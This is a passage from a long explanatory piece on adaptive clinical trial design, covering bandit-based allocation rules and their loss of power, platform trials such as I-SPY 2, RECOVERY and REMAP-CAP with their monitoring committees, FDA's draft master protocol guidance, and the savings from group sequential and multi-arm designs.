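A real trial breaks the first condition because it ends, and learning is worth less as the end approaches. The Whittle index adjusts for this by considering only stopping rules that stop by the last remaining patient. In a trial with no discounting, an untried treatment has a Whittle index of 0.856 when 80 patients are left, 0.811 when 40 are left, and 0.5 for the last patient. The Whittle rule is not exactly optimal, but it usually comes close in simulations.

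### Many successes and little proof

Villar and colleagues tried these rules in two simulated trials. In the first, the success rates were 30% on the control and 50% on the new treatment. In the second, one of three new treatments had a success rate of 50%, and the other two and the control had 30%. The target false-positive rate was 5%.

| Trial | Design | Successes | Share on best arm | Power | Type I error |
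|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 148 patients | Even odds | 59.2 | 50.1% | 80.9% | 5.2% |
| | Thall and Wathen (c rising to ½) | 64.9 | 68.5% | 79.5% | 6.6% |
| | Randomized Gittins | 65.5 | 70.5% | 78.5% | 6.3% |
| | Gittins index | 70.2 | 86.2% | 36.4% | 5.3% |
| | Whittle index | 70.7 | 87.8% | 28.2% | 4.8% |
| 4 arms, 423 patients | Even odds | 148.0 | 25.0% | 81.4% | 4.7% |
| | Thall and Wathen (c rising to ½) | 172.2 | 52.9% | 88.4% | 5.6% |
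| | Gittins index | 198.3 | 83.1% | 42.8% | 4.8% |
| | Controlled Gittins | 182.1 | 64.0% | 92.5% | 3.4% |

In the two-arm trial, assigning patients to either treatment with equal probability produces 59 successes. The Gittins rule raises this to 70, and giving everyone the better treatment would raise it to 74. But the Gittins rule also reduces the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real difference between the treatments, from 81% to 36%.

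The rule abandoned the better treatment in only 0.35% of simulated trials, but it assigns too few patients to the other treatment to reliably show a difference. On average, 19 patients receive the control and 129 the new treatment, which makes the comparison about as precise as an evenly split trial of 71 patients. Such a trial would have about 54% power. The rule's actual power is lower, probably in part because the number of control patients varies a lot, and many trials have far fewer than 19.

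If doctors wait for a significant result before adopting the new treatment, splitting patients evenly produces more successes overall once more than about 124 people remain to be treated after the trial. The "optimal" design is therefore best only if the trial includes more than half of all the patients to be treated during or after it, or if doctors will act on weaker evidence.

Mathematically optimal designs can have very low statistical power even when the patient population is small. Villar and colleagues also simulated a trial of 80 patients in four arms, with success rates from 30% to 60%. The Gittins rule produced an average of 41.6 successes, against 36.0 with equal randomization, but its power to detect a real difference was 0.2%. Equal randomization had a power of only 30%, so a sponsor who chose the Gittins rule would be giving up a chance of proof that was already poor.

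### Assignments that a doctor can predict

The Gittins and Whittle rules and ordinary backward induction randomize only to break ties. This makes the next patient's treatment predictable, which is why FDA's E20 draft discourages such rules. Three modifications add randomization.

The randomized Gittins rule in the table adds a random bonus to each arm's index, and the bonus shrinks as the arm gains patients. In the two-arm trial, it restores power to 78.5% but produces about five fewer successes, and its false-positive rate is slightly above the limit.

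Villar, Wason and Bowden proposed the forward-looking Gittins index, which assigns patients in blocks, in *Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-arm Clinical Trials* (2015). Suppose treatment A has one success and one failure, treatment B has one success and two failures, and the next block has two patients. The ordinary Gittins rule would give A to the first patient. There is a 50% chance that A would work, and then the second patient would also get A. If A failed, the treatments would have equal records, and the second patient would get either one with equal probability. The ordinary rule would therefore give A to 1.75 of the two patients on average, so the forward-looking version gives each patient an 87.5% chance of A.

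As in any staged design, patients in the same block can't benefit from one another's outcomes. A small block may also make treatment assignments certain again. If B had one more failure, A would stay ahead even if it failed on the first patient, so both patients would be certain to get A. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* (Smith and Villar, 2017) extends the Gittins approach to outcomes measured on a continuous scale. *Covariate-Adjusted Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-Arm Clinical Trials* (Villar and Rosenberger, 2017) extends it to allow for differences between patients by treating each combination of treatment and patient category as a separate arm, which spreads the same number of patients over more arms.

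Williamson and colleagues changed the backward induction used to compute the optimal design. At each step, their design gives the preferred treatment with a probability of 90% and the other with 10%. It also heavily penalizes any trial that ends with less than 15% of its patients on either arm. In simulations with 75 patients, the unmodified optimal design never reached 30% power, whatever the difference between the treatments. With both changes, power was slightly below that of assigning patients with even odds, and the share of patients on the better treatment was at most about 10 percentage points below the optimum.

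If one arm is still short of its minimum number of patients near the end of the trial, the design has to assign patients to it then, when the evidence against that treatment is usually strongest. In an example with success rates of 50% and 70%, many of the patients assigned to the worse arm were among the last 15. Someone who knew the data and the rule could still guess the next assignment correctly nine times in ten.

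### Outcomes that arrive late

All of these calculations assume that each outcome arrives before the next assignment. In the invented trial, an outcome takes 30 days. If the trial recruits ten patients a week, about 43 are always waiting for a result, and the rule has to assign the next patient without those results. Williamson and colleagues reply that recruitment in rare diseases can take years, so the assumption may be reasonable there.

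Assigning patients in blocks helps if the outcomes from one block arrive before the next begins. Designs that assign patients one at a time may also tolerate some delay. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) cites a 2021 study in which backward induction with randomization and a minimum number of patients per arm was robust to delayed outcomes. It does not establish whether its own, more general design would also be robust.

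Work from 2026 addresses delayed outcomes mainly for rules that steer a trial towards a target split. *Efficient Doubly Adaptive Biased Coin Designs for Multiple Treatments* (2026) proposes updating the estimates whenever outcomes come in. *Group Efficient Randomized-Adaptive Designs with Delayed and Missing Responses* (2026) enrolls patients in groups and allows for those who drop out before their outcome is known. *Efficient Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-arm Trials with Prioritized Composite Endpoints* (2026) ranks several outcomes by importance and uses the next one while a more important one is pending.

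The theory in these papers describes what happens as a trial grows large, so it offers little assurance for a disease with 80 patients. It also can't make up for the benefit that people lost because they were assigned a treatment before the relevant outcomes arrived.

### Biased estimates and changing care

The downward bias of response-adaptive randomization can be severe under the Gittins rule, which may abandon an arm altogether. In the two-arm simulation, the control's estimated success rate averaged 22.8% instead of the true 30%. The estimate for the new treatment was nearly right, so its apparent benefit was about 27 percentage points instead of 20. Williamson and colleagues found a bias of up to 20 points with the unmodified optimal design. Randomizing the allocation cut the maximum bias to 2.7 points, and adding the minimum number of patients per arm cut it to 1.4.

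Time trends are harder to deal with, because the usual remedies fail. Once the rule has settled on one treatment, a stratified analysis has no patients on the other arm for comparison. A re-randomization test fails too, because with the outcomes held fixed, a deterministic rule makes the same assignments on every rerun, apart from ties.

Reserving a fixed share of patients for the control arm solves much of the problem. The controlled Gittins design assigns one patient in four to the control throughout a four-arm trial and uses the Gittins index to divide the rest among the new treatments. In the simulation, it produced 16 fewer successes than the unrestricted rule but raised power from 43% to 92.5%, higher than with equal randomization. Time trends can still bias comparisons between the new treatments. The design also doesn't help in a two-arm trial, because reserving half the patients for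 the control is the same as splitting them evenly.

### The record of use

In 1985 Peter Armitage suggested that either "the theoreticians have got hold of the wrong problem" or trialists were ignoring useful theory. Thirty years later, Villar and colleagues wrote that bandit models had yet to find any real application in clinical trials. Williamson and colleagues knew of no application in 2016, and *A novel statistical test for treatment differences in clinical trials* reported no known application in 2021. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025) still describes a "continual hesitance" to use bandit methods, and lists lost power and difficult analysis among the perceived obstacles to approval. A trial may have used a bandit design since 2021 without much notice, but there is no sign of regular use.

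Jacko seems to disagree, since he wrote in 2019 that a growing number of trials, mainly in cancer, were implementing bandit-based designs. Yet he also co-wrote the 2016 paper that reported no known examples. He was probably using "bandit-based" more broadly in 2019, to include Bayesian randomization in trials that group patients by genetic markers. One such trial, I-SPY 2, uses a rule related to Thompson's. Robertson and colleagues count such trials as response-adaptive randomization but exclude the Gittins index from their definition because it doesn't randomize.

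Some of the repairs have been used in trials with these related designs. *StratosPHere 2* is a trial of two drugs for a rare inherited form of pulmonary arterial hypertension, which is high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. A patient's odds of being assigned to each treatment shift with the results, but the design guarantees a minimum number of patients on placebo. The investigators fixed that minimum and the algorithm's settings before collecting data, and are keeping them secret until the trial ends so that nobody can predict the assignments.

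The simulations suggest why a sponsor who wants to treat patients better during a trial might choose Thall and Wathen's rule over controlled Gittins. The rule is simpler, regulators have seen it before, and it provides much of the benefit. In the four-arm trial of 423 patients, it produced 24 more successes than equal randomization and had more power. Controlled Gittins produced another ten successes. In the 80-patient trial, the two designs had almost the same number of successes, about 38, although controlled Gittins had more power (35% against 25%).

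## How are trials that run for years and add new treatments governed?

A *platform trial* has no fixed end and no fixed list of treatments, which makes it hard to meet the demand that planners write down every change before the trial starts. For example, the breast cancer trial I-SPY 2 opened in 2010 and some years later tested pembrolizumab, a drug that no patient had received when the trial opened, so the planners could not have listed it in their protocol. Planners can still write down how they will add a treatment, how they will compare it with the control group, and what result will lead them to remove it.

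### A core protocol with an appendix for each treatment

A master protocol governs trials that run for years and add new treatments. FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), a revised draft guidance, defines it as a protocol with several substudies, each evaluating one drug in one disease or subtype. The core contains what the substudies share, such as the visit schedule, measurements, randomization system and monitoring committee. Each treatment has an appendix with its own dose, exclusions and safety checks. *Bayesian adaptive clinical trial designs for respiratory medicine* explains that adding a treatment requires an amendment and an appendix but not a new trial.

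In the United States, the sponsor submits a new substudy at least 30 days before starting it, so FDA can check the risk to patients. The agency also wants a copy of the protocol with every change marked and a note on the status of all the other substudies. It can put one substudy on hold while the rest continue, or halt the whole trial if the problem is in the part of the protocol that all substudies share. The sponsor can make a change without waiting if it removes an immediate danger to patients.

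In effect, then, the rules for each treatment must be written before its first patient enrolls. A rule written in year four for drug D still comes before any results on D. But by then the control group has produced plenty of results, and anyone who knew them could pick an outcome on which the control patients had done unusually badly. Keeping those results confidential therefore also protects the tests of treatments that have not joined yet.

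The main economy of a platform is that all its drugs share one control group. That group should be larger than any of the others, because every comparison uses it. If a share p of the patients goes to the control group and k drugs split the rest equally, the variance of each comparison is proportional to

k ÷ (1 − p) + 1 ÷ p

This is smallest at p = 1 ÷ (1 + √k), which gives the control group √k patients for each patient on a given drug. With 600 patients and four drugs, the best split is 200 controls and 100 patients per drug. The variance is then 10% lower than with 120 patients in every group. A patient's chance of landing in the control group is one in three, still lower than the one in two chance in an ordinary two-arm trial.

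### I-SPY 2 and graduation on a prediction

I-SPY 2 tests drugs given before surgery to women with early breast cancer. Its endpoint is a pathological complete response, meaning no invasive cancer in the breast or lymph node tissue removed at surgery. The trial classifies tumors into eight subtypes by two receptors and a genetic test. According to *Neoadjuvant T-DM1/pertuzumab and paclitaxel/trastuzumab/pertuzumab for HER2+ breast cancer*, 20% of patients go to the control arm, and response-adaptive randomization (RAR) steers the others towards whichever drugs look best for their subtype. Because surgery comes months after the first dose, the statistical model also uses MRI scans from weeks 3 and 12, according to *Multi-platform biomarkers of response to an immune checkpoint inhibitor*.

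For each of ten groups of tumors, the model estimates the chance that a drug would beat the control in a hypothetical trial of 300 patients, split evenly between the two. The drug "graduates" if that chance is at least 85% in any group, and the trial drops it if the chance falls below 10% in all ten. The trial also stops assigning patients to a drug once it has been given to a maximum number of them.

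The prediction accounts for how uncertain the drug's effect may still be. A 300-patient trial would almost certainly detect a difference between response rates of 50% and 25%, but it would detect a difference between 40% and 30% only about 45% of the time. If both pairs of rates are plausible after 70 patients, the predicted chance of success lies in between, so a drug with a very strong but uncertain result may not graduate.

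The combination of veliparib, a drug that blocks DNA repair, with the older chemotherapy carboplatin was an early graduate. *The BRCA1ness signature is associated significantly with response to PARP inhibitor treatment* reports 72 patients on the combination and 44 concurrent controls. In triple-negative cancers, which lack the usual drug targets, the model estimated a response rate of 51% for the combination and 26% for standard chemotherapy, according to *Expanding the Use of PARP Inhibitors as Monotherapy and in Combination*. The uncertainty was large, with 95% intervals of 36% to 66% for the combination and 9% to 43% for the control. The predicted chance of success in the 300-patient trial was 88%.

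The real phase 3 trial, BrighTNess, gave standard chemotherapy to all three of its arms. The response rate was 53% in the arm that also got carboplatin and veliparib, 58% in the arm that added only carboplatin, and 31% in the arm that got neither. So the combination beat standard chemotherapy by nearly as much as I-SPY 2 had estimated, but veliparib added no detectable benefit. It didn't detectably improve later survival without relapse either (hazard ratio 1.12, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.72).

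Graduation correctly indicated that the combination of veliparib and carboplatin worked, which was the question in the protocol. But I-SPY 2 had no arm with carboplatin alone, so it could not separate the effects of the two drugs. Adding that arm would have taken patients from other candidate treatments. Leaving it out may be sensible in an exploratory trial, since BrighTNess showed that veliparib added nothing before anyone approved it for these patients. But a regulator who had treated graduation as proof would have licensed an ineffective drug. By contrast, *Recent advances in neoadjuvant therapy for breast cancer* notes that a phase 3 trial, KEYNOTE-522, confirmed pembrolizumab's benefit in triple-negative disease.

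### RECOVERY and the first 89 days

RECOVERY, the British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, had a much simpler design. Its investigators began drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020 and randomized the first patient on 19 March. They assigned two patients to usual care for every one on each treatment, which is exactly the √k ratio for the four treatments of the first phase. They did not change the ratio in response to results.

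The arms were not entirely settled even then. An early version of the protocol listed interferon beta, which a later version replaced with azithromycin, according to *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap*.

*Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022), written by the committee's members, describes a looser decision rule than any in I-SPY 2. The committee's charter had no firm stopping thresholds. Members were to judge whether the evidence on deaths was strong enough "to affect national and global treatment strategies". In practice, they would not consider recommending an early stop for benefit until the reduction in deaths was at least 3 to 3.5 standard errors. This requirement was so strict that even 20 looks at the data would hardly raise the false-positive rate, so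 the committee could meet every two weeks.

The planned sample size was at first "as many as possible". By mid-May the investigators knew that about a quarter of all patients were dying, and they calculated that they needed 2,000 patients on each treatment and 4,000 controls to detect a one-fifth reduction in deaths. They based this calculation on the overall death rate, without seeing the comparison between arms.

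On 28 May the committee reviewed data on 1,998 patients assigned to the steroid dexamethasone. Deaths were 14% lower than with usual care (p = 0.0098). This difference was about 2.6 standard errors, below the committee's threshold, and the drug seemed to be harming patients who did not need oxygen, so the committee let follow-up continue. The investigators, who still did not know these results, closed the arm on 8 June because it had reached its planned size. They announced the result on 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined.

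*Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that 176 hospitals had randomized 11,303 patients by the closing date. Of these, 6,425 were in the dexamethasone comparison. The systematic review *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19* reports 482 deaths among 2,104 patients on dexamethasone (22.9%) and 1,110 among 4,321 on usual care (25.7%). The drug reduced deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators but did not reduce them among patients who needed no oxygen.

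The same review rated the trial at high risk of bias and its evidence as low-certainty. Doctors knew who was getting dexamethasone, which could have affected other parts of a patient's care but is very unlikely to have affected whether a patient was recorded as dead.

RECOVERY's dexamethasone result, the most celebrated from any adaptive platform, owed little to adaptation in the narrow sense. No interim result changed patients' odds of being assigned to each treatment or stopped the dexamethasone arm early. The trial was fast because its procedures were simple, a huge number of hospitals took part and its protocol could test four treatments at once. The platform structure mattered more later, when RECOVERY could add new drugs without starting again. It had assessed 14 treatments in adults by February 2022.

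### REMAP-CAP and several questions for each patient

Doctors conceived the pneumonia trial REMAP-CAP after the 2009 influenza pandemic so that a platform would already be running when the next pandemic arrived. It has enrolled patients since 2016. When COVID-19 appeared, its investigators switched on a pandemic mode they had prepared in advance.

The trial groups treatments into domains, such as antibiotics, steroids or drugs that calm the immune system. Each domain has two or more options, usually including no treatment. A patient receives only one option in a domain but can enter several domains at once. *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care* reports that nearly half of the patients had been randomized in more than one domain.

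Layering treatments solves a problem that RECOVERY's committee faced in the trial's first weeks. Four treatments were competing for the same patients, so each extra week spent confirming that one was useless delayed the answer on another. From April 2020, RECOVERY also began to add treatments in layers. Layering has limits, because two drugs may duplicate or counteract each other, or be dangerous together.

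REMAP-CAP uses RAR within its domains and sets its thresholds as probabilities. A treatment succeeds when the model puts the probability that it is better than the control above 99%. It is judged futile when there is more than a 95% chance that it improves the odds of a good outcome by less than 20%. With a weak prior, the 99% threshold corresponds to a lead of about 2.3 standard errors, and a useless treatment checked against it at five evenly spaced analyses would pass about 3% of the time. RECOVERY's committee wanted considerably stronger evidence. Had it applied the 99% threshold to the overall death rate, dexamethasone would have passed on 28 May.

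In November 2020 the trial's investigators announced that tocilizumab, an arthritis drug, had crossed the threshold with a probability of 99.75%. In the full results, 27% of patients given tocilizumab or the related drug sarilumab died in hospital, compared with 36% of the controls.

### Who could look, who could stop and who could add

| | I-SPY 2 | RECOVERY | REMAP-CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw interim comparisons | Statisticians running the model; monitoring board | Monitoring committee, including two non-voting statisticians | Statisticians running the model; monitoring board |
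| Could end an arm | Preset thresholds, under the board's supervision | Investigators, on the committee's advice or at the planned size | Preset triggers, reported by the board to the steering committee; the steering committee itself on outside evidence |
| Chose new treatments | A committee for selecting drugs | Investigators, with a government advisory group setting priorities | Steering committee and specialists for each domain |

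New treatments also had to pass the usual regulatory and ethical review. In all three trials, the people choosing the next treatment did not see the interim comparisons for the current ones. RECOVERY's committee says it had no part in selecting drugs. If it had, its choices could have revealed the interim results. For example, asking for a second steroid in May 2020 would have given away the dexamethasone result.

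The committees had very different amounts of discretion. In I-SPY 2 and REMAP-CAP, the designers made most of the judgments before any patient joined, when they chose the model and its thresholds. The board's task was to check that the model was working and that nobody was coming to harm. RECOVERY's investigators left the judgment to a committee of experienced trialists and doctors, and gave it a one-sentence criterion to interpret. An outsider could have simulated either of the first two trials in advance and calculated how often a useless drug would succeed. A simulation of RECOVERY would have to include the committee's informal bar of 3 to 3.5 standard errors, which did not appear in the charter.

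### When news arrives from outside

If a platform trial runs for years, another study will eventually answer one of its questions. No protocol can list these events in advance, and the trials' investigators handled them differently.

On 22 May 2020 the *Lancet* published an analysis of hospital records in which patients given hydroxychloroquine were 34% more likely to die. The British regulator, the MHRA, told RECOVERY's investigators to stop recruiting to their hydroxychloroquine arm immediately. The trial's data monitoring committee already had some concerns. Nine days earlier it had seen a slightly higher death rate among 1,387 patients on the drug than among 2,813 controls, though chance could easily explain the difference. The committee reviewed the data again over a holiday weekend and declined to give the MHRA the death figures by arm, and recruitment continued.

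By 4 June the data ruled out even a modest benefit, and the investigators closed the arm the next day. The *Lancet* retracted its article at about the same time. In RECOVERY's final analysis, 27.0% of patients on hydroxychloroquine died, compared with 25.0% on usual care, a difference compatible with no effect. If the trial had stopped in May, the best evidence on a drug that doctors were using around the world would have been a retracted paper and an inconclusive trial.

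A second dispute began that October, when the monitoring board of a company trial advised against giving the sickest patients an antibody treatment that RECOVERY was also testing. RECOVERY's committee reviewed the data from its own trial within six days. Its chair then spoke in confidence to the other board's chair, and the committee recommended that RECOVERY continue. The MHRA again asked for the results by arm, but eventually accepted a list of the outcomes reviewed, with the numbers of patients and deaths for both arms combined.

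Sandercock and colleagues argue that a regulator who helps to monitor a trial can't judge it objectively afterwards, and that early figures may leak or lead to the trial being stopped too soon. Those are good reasons, and both decisions turned out well. But this is the committee's account, and the trial's chief investigators had nominated its members. A regulator with a legal duty to protect patients had to take a great deal on trust. For the next pandemic, the committee recommends settling its role with regulators early and publishing its members' names.

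REMAP-CAP's steering committee stopped the trial's steroid domain on 17 June 2020, the day after RECOVERY announced the dexamethasone result. The domain was comparing two ways of giving hydrocortisone, a similar drug, with no steroid. It had not crossed any of its thresholds, but once doctors believed that steroids saved lives, they could no longer assign patients to treatment at random. In the 384 patients analyzed, the probabilities that the two hydrocortisone schedules were better than none were 93% and 80%, so the domain ended without a conclusion. Its data still contributed to a World Health Organization analysis of seven steroid trials, which found fewer deaths with steroids.

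The reverse happened in November, when REMAP-CAP issued its press release on tocilizumab. RECOVERY had 1,858 patients in its own tocilizumab comparison, and its committee met the same day and recommended continuing. The press release covered only 303 patients and did not give the size of the benefit, whereas the dexamethasone announcement had described a large effect in thousands of patients. A probability of 99.75% also corresponds to only about 2.8 standard errors, which is below RECOVERY's threshold.

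RECOVERY continued to 4,116 patients and found that 31% died with tocilizumab and 35% without it. About half of the 2,258 patients who joined after the press release were assigned to usual care, and around 45 of them may have died because the trial continued. By continuing, doctors learned that the drug also helped patients who were already taking dexamethasone and that it worked outside intensive care. Anscombe and Colton counted future patients equally, and on their reasoning a worldwide epidemic easily justifies continuing, though the decision was worse for the patients assigned to usual care that winter.

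### Controls from before a drug arrived

Suppose a platform enrolls 300 control patients in its first year, of whom 30% die, and 300 in its second year, when better nursing has reduced deaths to 20%. Drug D joins at the start of the second year and has no effect, so 20% of its 300 patients also die. That matches the second-year controls, but if D is compared with all 600 controls, it seems to cut deaths from 25% to 20%, and the usual test would declare it effective about 40% of the time instead of 2.5%.

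The first-year patients are *non-concurrent controls* because they joined when nobody could have been assigned to D. Comparing them with patients on D risks the same distortion from time trends as response-adaptive randomization, even if the odds of assignment never change. A successful platform also creates such trends by changing usual care. After 16 June 2020, dexamethasone became part of usual care for the sickest patients in RECOVERY's hospitals, so any later drug would have looked better when compared with the controls from April.

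Sponsors want to include these patients because their data already exist. In the example, using all 600 controls would make the comparison as precise as a trial with 400 patients in each arm instead of 300. For a rare disease, testing the drug might be impossible without the extra controls.

Statisticians can try to remove the trend. If drug A was in the platform in both years, a model can use data from its patients to estimate how much outcomes improved, then subtract that improvement from D's apparent benefit. This works only if outcomes improved equally for A's patients and the controls. Suppose the improvement came from giving everyone dexamethasone, and A acts in much the same way. A's patients would gain less than the controls did, and the correction would be too small.

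FDA therefore wants the primary comparison to be between patients who got the drug and control patients who could have been assigned to it. That also excludes some control patients who joined during the same period, such as people with weak kidneys if the drug is toxic to kidneys, or patients at a hospital that didn't offer it. The draft allows exceptions in "rare circumstances", mainly for rare diseases and exploratory trials. The sponsor must agree on the method with the agency before the trial starts, so that nobody can decide to include older controls after seeing that those patients did badly. The sponsor must also show what the result would be without the older controls.

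REMAP-CAP has gone further than this default. After tocilizumab succeeded, the trial closed the no-treatment option in its immune domain but kept assigning patients among the remaining drugs. Most of its sarilumab patients joined after that, so the comparison of sarilumab with no treatment relied on earlier controls and a model that adjusted for time. Withholding an effective drug to get a cleaner comparison would have been hard to justify. A drug that joins a platform after the platform has closed its control option can be compared fairly only with the other active drugs.

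### The 2026 draft and its critics

The June 2026 text of FDA's master protocol guidance replaces a draft from December 2023. The largest addition, according to RAPS's *FDA revises master protocol guidance with new section on basket trials*, covers trials that test one drug in several diseases. FDA accepts using the result in one disease to support the result in another if there is a scientific reason to expect similar effects, but warns that this can make the drug look effective in a disease where it isn't.

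The draft generally lets a platform trial test many drugs without tightening its error limit. Fourteen ineffective drugs tested at 2.5% would produce 0.35 false positives on average, whether they were tested on one platform or in 14 separate trials, and nobody corrects for the number of separate trials. This reasoning doesn't extend to several doses of the same drug, because those tests are attempts to prove nearly the same thing.

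Sharing a control group makes errors more likely to occur together, because if the controls happen to do badly, every drug looks better by comparison. For two useless drugs and groups of equal size, sharing lowers the chance that at least one passes from 4.9% in separate trials to about 4.5%, but raises the chance that both pass from 0.06% to about 0.46%. Doubling the control group lowers the chance that both pass to about 0.27%, which is another reason to make it larger than the treatment groups.

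When drugs share controls, publishing one drug's results can also reveal another's. Suppose drugs A and B share 200 controls, and B's sponsor knows from pooled figures that 90 of the 400 patients on B or control have died. The platform then publishes its result for A, including 60 deaths among the controls. B's sponsor can now calculate that only 30 of the 200 patients on B died. FDA suggests restricting access even to pooled figures when the platform is about to report on another drug, and wants the plan for data access agreed at the design stage.

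Consent can also introduce bias. If patients are told only about the drug they have been assigned to, after the first step of randomization, and fear leads more of them to refuse drug A than drug B, the people left in A's substudy are no longer comparable with the shared controls. The draft therefore recommends that patients consent to all the possible arms beforehand, which makes consent forms long. RAPS's *Stakeholders seek to reshape FDA’s guidance for master protocols* reported that informed consent was already among the subjects that drew suggestions in 2024.

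RAPS's *Industry, patient groups seek changes to FDA's revised master protocols guidance* summarizes further requests for changes to the revised guidance, which is still a draft. Two industry groups wanted the FDA to align more closely with regulators in other countries. This matters to a trial like REMAP-CAP, which needs approval for each new domain in many countries. A group representing trial sites doubted that the guidance was practical for the hospitals that carry out trials.

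### After the pandemic

All three trials continued beyond their original questions. I-SPY 2 has moved to I-SPY 2.2, in which patients who respond poorly to one treatment can go on to another before surgery. RECOVERY extended its work to influenza and other pneumonias. By early 2024, REMAP-CAP had enrolled more than 13,000 patients in over 300 hospitals and had reported on nine domains. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, a 2025 review, describes it as still running.

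Newer platform trials have copied RECOVERY and REMAP-CAP. British specialists in children's intensive care started one in January 2025, and *The Paediatric Intensive Care Adaptive Platform Trial (PIVOTAL)* says it builds on those two trials.

A platform can also run short of treatments to test. Precision Promise, an American platform for pancreatic cancer, attracted only two drugs between 2020 and 2024, and neither helped. Its founders handed it to a new sponsor, which decided to restart it under another name. A standing network of hospitals, committees and software is worth its cost only if companies keep bringing drugs, but a company may prefer to run its own trial, where it controls the protocol and doesn't share a control group with rivals.

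## How much have adaptive designs saved, and which have regulators accepted?

The single look in the invented trial cuts average enrollment from 1,030 patients to about 870 if the drug is as good as hoped. More looks lower the average further, but the sponsor must then be ready to enroll more patients than in the fixed trial. The table shows the trial sizes that give 90% power with five looks, with percentages relative to the fixed trial. These versions stop early only for success.

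| Design | Maximum | Average if the drug adds 10 points | Average if the drug is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analysis | 1,030 | 1,030 | 1,030 |
| Pocock, five looks | 1,243 (121%) | 706 (69%) | 1,228 (119%) |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | 1,057 (103%) | 773 (75%) | 1,053 (102%) |

The maximum sample size rises because the stricter final threshold would otherwise reduce the trial's power, but the average falls because trials of an effective drug seldom reach the maximum. About 21% of Pocock trials of such a drug stop at the first look, with 249 patients, and about two-thirds have stopped by the third. SAS's software manual *The SEQDESIGN Procedure* also notes that designs with a larger maximum tend to have a smaller average when the drug works.

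Adding more looks soon yields little further saving. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* puts the average sample size for a three-look Pocock design at 72% of the fixed trial's, so going from three looks to five saves only about three more percentage points.

If the drug is useless, designs that can stop early only for benefit save nothing, because the trial nearly always runs to its maximum size, which is larger than a fixed trial's. *Group Sequential Designs and Sample Size Re-estimation* (Jennison, 2024) gives a typical average sample size of 60 to 70% of a fixed trial's, but for tests that can also stop for lack of benefit. Even when the drug has some effect, a Pocock design can enroll more patients on average than expected. This happened in a hypothetical case in *Expected Value of Sample Information to Guide the Design*, because many trials reached the final analysis.

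The table also assumes that outcomes are known immediately. If about 43 patients are always waiting for a result, as they are at ten recruits a week, Pocock's average saving falls from 324 patients to about 289. Stopping early also yields less safety data. If a side effect affects one patient in 200, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 124 people on the new drug at the first Pocock look will have it, compared with 92% for the 515 people on the drug in the fixed trial.

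### Six arms at once in STAMPEDE

A *multi-arm multi-stage* trial tests several treatments against one control group and drops any that fall short at planned interim analyses. STAMPEDE, a trial for men starting long-term hormone therapy for prostate cancer, opened in 2005 with five experimental arms. These arms added docetaxel, zoledronic acid and celecoxib, alone or in combination, to standard care (*Incorporating Biomarker Stratification into STAMPEDE*). Sydes, Parmar and colleagues (2009) call it the first trial of this design to use multiple arms and stages at the same time (*Issues in applying multi-arm multi-stage methodology to a clinical trial*).

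The final analysis of each treatment used survival, which takes years to measure, so the early looks used failure-free survival, roughly the time until the cancer gets worse or kills the patient. At each look, the statisticians calculated a hazard ratio, the rate of such failures in an arm divided by the rate in the control group. *Assessing the impact of efficacy stopping rules on the error rates* gives the limits for the original arms.

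| Look | Failures in the control group | Drop the arm if its hazard ratio exceeds | Chance that a useless arm passes this look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 216 | 0.92 | 25% |
| 3 | 334 | 0.89 | 10% |

A useless arm therefore has at most a 10% chance of passing all three looks. A treatment with the target hazard ratio of 0.75 passes each look 95% of the time, so the three together wrongly drop it in at most 15% of trials. The rule would also drop a treatment that lengthened survival without delaying failure.

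The two arms with celecoxib stopped at the second interim analysis. The trial's data could not show why the drug failed. *Celecoxib plus hormone therapy versus hormone therapy alone for hormone-sensitive prostate cancer* suggests that the tumors may have lacked the drug's target, or that the dose or length of treatment was inadequate. The planners had shortened the celecoxib treatment after reports of heart problems with a related drug, rofecoxib. Docetaxel lengthened survival, but zoledronic acid alone did not. *Flexible trial design in practice* (Sydes, Parmar and colleagues, 2012) describes how the team dropped arms and added new ones partway through. One of the added treatments, abiraterone, also lengthened survival.

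*Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* reports that recruitment to the original arms took more than seven years, from late 2005 until early 2013, and that the final analysis needed 401 deaths in the control group. *Clinical trial design in the era of precision medicine* puts total enrollment at more than 10,000 patients.

STAMPEDE compared five treatments with a shared control group, assigning two patients to control for each one on a given treatment. Five separate two-arm trials with the same precision would have needed about 90% more patients. That saving comes entirely from sharing the control group, so STAMPEDE would have achieved it without dropping any arms. Dropping celecoxib added a further saving, mainly by freeing patients for the other arms.

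### Three trials that chose a dose midway

Companies usually choose a dose in one trial and test it in another. A *seamless* trial does both, with an interim analysis between the two stages. The INHANCE trial used this design to test indacaterol, an inhaled drug for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). *Clinical trial design in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* lists the arms in the trial's first stage: four doses from 75 to 600 micrograms, two established drugs and a placebo.

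An independent committee kept two doses of indacaterol after 770 patients had completed two weeks of treatment, according to *An Overview of Adaptive Designs and Some of Their Challenges*. In the second stage, 1,683 patients received one of those doses, one of two established drugs or placebo. *Characterization of the bronchodilatory dose response to indacaterol* reports that the committee chose 150 micrograms because it was the lowest dose with better results than both established drugs, and 300 micrograms because it was the next dose up. Both doses improved breathing over 26 weeks, and more than 40 countries approved them.

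FDA did not accept the committee's choice. It asked for more work on the dose and in 2011 approved 75 micrograms, which the committee had dropped. The committee had applied its rule properly, but the rule was designed to find a dose that would beat competing drugs, while FDA wanted the lowest dose that gave most of the benefit.

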